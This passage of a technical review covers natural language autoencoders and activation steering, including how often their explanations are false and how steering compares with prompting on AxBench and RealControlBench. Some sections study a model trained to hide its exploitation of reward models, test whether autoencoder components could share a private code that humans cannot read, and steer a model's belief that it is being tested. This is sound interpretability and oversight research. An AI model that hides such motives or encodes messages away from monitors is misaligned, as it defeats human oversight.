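These results do not show that the verbalizer's explanation of the activation matters, because Vitenko inserted the same sentence everywhere and did not test text written from scratch. HyperSteer, an earlier method, uses no verbalizer. It trains a language model to turn a written prompt directly into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as the closest precedent for their reconstructor.

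A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model, but weaker evidence that the original explanation was correct. Even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit, subtracting the reconstruction of the rabbit text from that of the mouse text might have given much the same vector. One could check by making the same edit to the explanation of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the original edit's success would not be evidence about the plan at the line break.

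### How often explanations are false

NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA correctly identified the theme but falsely stated that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". In the rhyme example, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and check the claims in such explanations. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

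Lek and colleagues independently tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare these with the source text. In another test, a model given only the explanation had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up | True continuation identified |
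|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

So an explanation can carry a lot of information about the text even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. A claim counts as supported only if the text states or implies it, so a correct guess about what comes next might count as unsupported. The share of false claims may therefore be lower than the share of unsupported ones.

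Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. The two groups used different target models and judges, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

Part of the cause may be that squared error rewards an explanation only if it improves the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation rules out east and west. The best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is still zero, so the explanation earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA instead trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, which rewards such partial information. Between 61% and 73% of the claims in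 its explanations were unsupported, compared with 78% to 84% for their ordinary NLAs, and usefulness scores were similar.

Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs) rewarded true claims directly, using a language model to check each explanation against the text and several sampled continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. When they used it only for the last 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones, accuracy improved substantially with little added vagueness. But the NLA also became less likely to report a concept the researchers had added to the target model's activations.

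Users can also check whether a claim recurs across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations share much of their information about the text, while a detail invented at one token is less likely to recur at the next. This check cannot expose an error that the verbalizer makes every time. Averaging the five vectors in the reward experiment relies on the same idea, since the effects of details that vary between explanations should partly cancel.

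These checks compare claims about the text with the transcript. They can't be used to verify claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most for choosing an edit.

### What a low rebuilding error shows

Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction close to the original activation shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. The explanation could still fail to describe what the activation represents, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents.

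At the extreme, the verbalizer and reconstructor could share a private code, hiding information in word choices or punctuation that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor, which would break a code that depended on exact wording. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training.

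Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One condensed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a loss because both rewrites remove information. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so the second result suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor. For example, naming two different kings could indicate that the text is about a king of a certain period.

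*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) repeated the test for a private code on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It measured how far rewriting an explanation moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median paraphrase moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the word order moved it by 15.2%. About 5% of paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would. The NLA's explanations seem to convey information mostly through ordinary English, with some exceptions.

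He also tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish a true explanation from a false one. He compared the original explanation with eight explanations of other conversations, and the original gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When he changed only a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%).

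That test assumes the verbalizer's own explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims in explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either. The test also used only 35 conversations. Still, its result agrees with one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. When they deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim increased the error more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

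In Denamganaï's measurements, changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. Two unit vectors 1.6 degrees apart differ by about 0.028. Steering with that difference at $\alpha = 0.5$ would magnify it about 18 times, including any part unrelated to the edited word. This may be a reason to change every related word, as in the rhyme example, or to average several edits.

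An NLA can also achieve a low error by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations shared runs averaging 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. So an FVE above 0.6 does not by itself show that an explanation describes anything beyond the text.

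Other evidence suggests that the ordinary version does more than quote. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA explanations than from the text. However, the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period as training continued, though reconstruction kept improving. Lek and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced explanations that differed in plausibility.

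A more direct check is to intervene on the target model first and then read the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 by adding a vector for the idea of being tested, then counted how many transcripts had explanations that mentioned a test. The count rose on all six evaluations and fell when they subtracted the vector. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond the same way. The explanations therefore track something related to testing, which may or may not be the model's belief that it is being tested.

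### Finding a hidden motive

Explanations with many false details can still help generate hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. Reward models score a model's answers during training. The agent had to discover the motive behind odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

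The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. Li and colleagues found that LatentQA's decoder could supply facts its target had never learned, and the verbalizer could similarly have drawn on its own weights rather than the activation. An auditor benefits either way, but a researcher could remove the motive by editing the explanation only if the motive was present in the activation.

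## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods

Most of the activation edits described so far were made to test a readout. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs an edit that works better than prompting or fine-tuning and doesn't make the responses worse in other ways.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features for these models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that worked the concept into an answer, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. Methods that learn from examples could use all 144 responses.

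Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ten general instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), addressed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer that clearly includes the bridge (2), partly addresses the instruction (1) and reads well (2) scores 1.5. A fluent essay on the bridge that ignores the instruction scores 0, although both answers would count as successes if they were scored simply by counting words about the bridge.

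For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and reported the score on the other five. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
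| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

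Prompting's lead came mainly from the results on the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small edit to its activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* counts it as activation steering. By that definition, the best activation steering method was well ahead of LoRA.

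Good detection did not lead to good steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

### ReFT-r1: one direction for detection and steering

A linear probe and ReFT-r1 each learn a single direction $w$ per concept and detect concepts about equally well, but ReFT-r1's average steering score is more than five times higher. A probe is trained only to separate texts with the concept from those without it. Wu and colleagues train ReFT-r1 so that adding its direction also makes the model more likely to write the training response.

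They first give each token in a text a detection score, which is the dot product of its activation with $w$, with negative values set to zero:

$$d_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

They then average the $k$ highest scores and use the result as the strength at which they add $w$ to every token's activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} d_j\Big)\,w$$

If the scores are (0.1, 4, 0, 2) and $k$ is 2, the strength is 3. Training minimises

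$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ h') \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \notin \text{top } k} d_j$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y$ is the response. The first term rewards a direction that makes the response more probable. Because the strength comes from the detection scores, $w$ can have a large effect only on texts where it also scores highly. The second term penalises the scores outside the top $k$ (here, 0.1), so that the detector responds to a few relevant tokens. When steering after training, the researcher sets the strength by hand.

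ReFT-r1 shows that a learned readout can steer fairly well if its training takes the model's output into account. It is less clear whether training for both readout and steering helps. A vector trained only to make the responses more probable scored just 0.026 in AxBench. But in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the same kind of vector introduced concepts slightly more strongly than ReFT-r1 on Gemma-2-2B, though it damaged the text more. The low AxBench score may therefore reflect the implementation more than the objective.

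### Later gains on AxBench and their costs

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAEs close to LoRA's AxBench score by using labelled data to select and name the features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to imitate what a successful prompt does to activations. The method's steering strength varies from token to token, whereas most methods use one strength throughout. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench but did worse on IFEval, which has more complex instructions that a single direction could not represent.

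A-PSR, which beat prompting overall in the earlier Gemma-2-9B results, is a version of this approach. It loses that lead when the evaluation covers more kinds of harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also tests knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. When harm is averaged across eleven possible side effects, no activation-steering method introduced concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more harm.

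Steering also lost more of its benefit than prompting when the instructions were not in English. On Gemma-2-2B, methods fitted to English data were tested on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its overall gain, while A-PSR kept 92%, ReFT-r1 66% and difference-of-means vectors 46%. The concept usually still appeared, but most methods harmed instruction following and fluency more than they did in English.

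*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculates AxBench scores under minimum ratings for fluency and instruction following. Once the minimum exceeds 1.2 out of 2, scores fall sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects. Unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the paper scored between 0.159 and 0.169, about the same as SAEs in the original benchmark. The two evaluations used different models and concepts, but scores that low may reflect hardly any steering.

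### DoLa and function vectors across model families

AxBench covers only two models from one family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests how well three published methods work on other models. One of them, DoLa, uses logit-lens readouts to change the model's output scores, rather than its activations, to make answers more factual.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers, so that a true answer gains more probability between an early layer and the last one. Before each new token, it applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer $P$ whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer $L$. It then scores each token by how much its probability $q$ has grown:

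$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

Tokens with a low probability at the last layer are excluded, and a softmax turns the other scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model's last layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 40% as the capital of Australia, while an early layer gives them 40% and 10%. The probabilities have grown by factors of 1.25 and 4, so DoLa chooses Canberra. If the early layer instead gives both cities 1%, the factors are 50 and 40, so DoLa chooses Sydney by the same ratio as the last layer does.

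Da Silva and colleagues found that most models resemble the second case. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low through the early layers and then rise at the same layer, which leaves DoLa little to contrast. They tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the best settings for each model, the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It did not change for five models and fell for the other three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it dropped from 44% to 39%.

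Even DoLa's original success on Llama was partly due to a scoring error. The DoLa paper added up the scores without applying the softmax, and this omission can favour answers because of their length. On another TruthfulQA measure, correcting the error reduced the gain from 23 points to 11.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, serve the same purpose but replace an activation instead of adding to it. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five solved examples.

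| Method | Reached half of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The score for each case is the highest found in a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads, so the method would probably do worse on new data. The recipe for function vectors also assumes that a few attention heads carry the task information, but on Mistral-7B v0.3 the vector for capitals had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the model's heads.

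Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained which models could be steered. Steering results from one or two models are therefore weak evidence about other models, and many decoders have no other steering results.

### RealControlBench

In October 2026, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on more practical tasks, using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it:

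- **Instruction following.** The model has to meet a format requirement, such as writing in lowercase or ending with "Hope this helps!" Under steering, it sees only the question and not the requirement.
- **Tool use.** An agent has to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool exists. Some tests continue over several turns, with tools that really run.
- **Reasoning.** Steering should improve accuracy on mathematics problems, including harder competitions that played no part in fitting the vector.
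- **Reasoning length.** Steering should shorten the solution without making the answer wrong.
- **Safety judgement.** The model has to say whether an agent's next command is safe.

The benchmark measures side effects through the tasks themselves. It checks whether a reply that meets the format still answers the question, whether a good first decision leads to a successful tool call, and whether a shorter solution is still correct.

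Three of the steering methods involve a learned decoder. One adds the weights of a linear probe. Another uses an SAE feature, and Cai and colleagues ran it only on Gemma. Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses probes to choose attention heads, then shifts the output of those heads along a difference of averages. The other three take their directions from statistics of the activations. CAA uses a difference of averages, PCA the main direction in which the activations vary, and LAT the main direction in which paired examples differ. The benchmark includes no lens and no decoder that produces text. These are the results on Gemma:

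| Method | Learned decoder | Instruction following | First tool decision | Follow-up tool call | Multi-turn tool use | Safety judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 0.5% | 33.8% |
| Prompt | – | 89.9% | 65.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% | 48.9% |
| CAA | No | 33.4% | 44.3% | 25.3% | 1.2% | 38.4% |
| PCA | No | 33.1% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 35.3% |
| LAT | No | 34.0% | 44.8% | 26.5% | 1.2% | 51.1% |
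| Linear probe | Yes | 30.3% | 39.5% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| SAE | Yes | 19.2% | 46.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% | 33.8% |
| ITI | Yes | 0.5% | 44.8% | 21.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

Prompting was far better at instruction following on all three models. No steering method produced the fixed ending "Hope this helps!", which requires several particular words in a particular place. A prompt can state these requirements exactly, so the task suits prompting.

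The best steering method beat prompting on multi-turn tool use, but all methods performed poorly. On Gemma, the gap was one conversation out of 600. On Llama, the linear probe succeeded in 7.0% of conversations and prompting in 4.7%. A better first decision did not guarantee a better outcome. On Qwen, PCA made the correct first decision slightly more often than prompting (42.0% versus 40.5%) but completed fewer follow-up calls (16.3% versus 24.5%).

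LAT raised Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 10.0% to 26.7%, but that is a change from three to eight of 30 problems. On Llama, it reduced the number solved from two to one. Shortening reasoning had the clearest side effect, which was lower accuracy. On Llama, the linear probe cut reasoning length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

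The safety results measure how well a model judges whether commands are safe, not whether it acts more safely. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that every method identified the same number of unsafe commands on Qwen and Gemma, so the gains there came from flagging fewer safe commands as unsafe.

### Strength, layer and position

A prompt passes through every layer of the model as ordinary input, which the model has been trained on extensively. An edit changes an activation partway through the model, so the person making it has to choose its location and size.

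In AxBench, stronger edits always made responses less relevant to the instruction. At earlier layers, the target concept also began to disappear from responses once the edits were strong enough. When *How to train your model organism* (2026) steered versions of Llama-3.1-8B towards honesty at every token, responses often became incoherent once the added vector was longer than the median activation. Adding a vector as long as the activation and perpendicular to it turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer.

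*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to rotate the activation towards the target without changing its length. But as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* notes, later layers rescale each activation to a fixed length before using it, so an edit affects them mainly by changing the activation's direction. Too large a rotation could still produce an activation that never normally occurs in the model.

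Editing fewer positions can allow a stronger edit. Vitenko added vectors with the same norm as the activation, but only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. The effect did not wear off over 50 paragraphs. With vectors twice as large, however, the largest model he tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B, hit its token limit in 39% of attempts. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering only the last token of the prompt with steering throughout the response, using only settings that keep at least 80% of the model's normal score on a general test.

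These choices can decide whether a method seems to work. In RealControlBench, a difference-of-means vector shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on mathematics problems by 3.2%, while Vitenko's shortened the same model's output on similar problems by 26.7%. The experiments also differed in other ways, since the unsteered model was right 80.6% of the time in the first and 97.8% in the second.

Steering with a fixed direction also applies the same change whether or not it is appropriate. Vitenko's vector for reducing doubt removes useful checks along with useless ones. A probe could predict fairly well whether the next check would correct a wrong answer (an AUROC of 0.84), but his two attempts at more selective steering did not improve the trade-off between length and accuracy.

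### Reasons to edit activations anyway

Some of a model's internal states are hard to produce with a prompt. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested can try to delete that suspicion from its activations, but writing "this is not a test" in the prompt might raise it. Similarly, a researcher can use a prompt to ask how many legs an ant has, but not to replace the model's representation of a spider with that of an ant halfway through an otherwise unchanged question.

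For such experiments, a precise effect matters more than a high steering score. Replacing "spider" with "ant" only has to change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The same edit might do badly in AxBench, which gives higher scores for bringing a topic into long responses. Coherence still matters, because a hypothesis is hard to test when the model's output makes no sense.

The strength of an activation edit can be adjusted continuously, whereas rewording a prompt has less predictable effects. At high enough strength, some methods introduce a concept more fully than prompting does, which may justify the side effects. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steering was better than prompting at removing concepts, a task that AxBench does not include.

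### The missing comparison

AxBench, RealControlBench and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* all omit the Jacobian lens, LatentQA, activation oracles and NLAs. There are no known results for any of these as steering methods on another common benchmark.

The closest test used decoders to interpret steering vectors rather than to steer. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 334 AxBench concepts in Qwen3.6-27B and used decoders to describe what each vector represents. A judge then tried to pick the right concept from ten options. It succeeded for 92.8% of vectors with an NLA's explanations, 85.3% with a summary of the Jacobian lens's top words, and 85.6% with text written by the steered model itself. A decoder can therefore identify a vector's concept even when the steered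 model's text doesn't make it obvious.

The broadest evidence for steering with the Jacobian lens concerns single words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* added lens vectors for 300 words halfway through 19 models. In 18 of the models, at least 92% of the words became the most probable of 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added. The vectors also shifted the probabilities of other words roughly as the lens predicted, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. These tests don't show whether the models could still write useful answers, or whether prompting would have worked better.

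For NLAs, the best available comparison is Vitenko's own. He tested his direction, built from edited explanations, against a prompt asking Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems concisely:

| Questions | Output saved, NLA direction | Accuracy change | Output saved, prompt | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 45.8% | −0.8 points | 34.9% | −0.1 points |
| GSM8K, 322 less reliably solved | 51.0% | −0.2 points | 32.1% | +2.6 points |
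| MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.1 points | 23.9% | −1.8 points |

The NLA direction reduced output more but usually lost more accuracy, so neither method was better overall. DEER, which stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in its answer is high, did slightly better than the NLA direction on 400 other MATH problems. DEER reduced output by 37.6% and accuracy by 2.9 points, while the NLA direction reduced them by 32.2% and 3.1 points.

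HyperSteer gives a rough idea of how an NLA's reconstructor might do on a wider range of concepts, since both turn text into a change to the activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that on Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer raised the concept score by 0.79 and lowered instruction following by 0.34, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered instruction following by 0.11. A reconstructor might do worse than HyperSteer, because HyperSteer is trained to steer and a reconstructor is trained only to rebuild activations.

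Researchers could test these decoders directly on AxBench's concepts and instructions. For each concept, they could add the Jacobian-lens vector of its main word, follow LatentQA's gradient towards a description of it, and add the difference between an NLA's reconstructions of two explanations, one with the concept and one without. Once trained, these decoders need no examples of the concept, whereas ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means vectors used 144, so the decoders could be useful even if they scored somewhat lower, particularly for new concepts. The Jacobian lens would probably struggle with concepts that no single word expresses, such as code with syntax errors.
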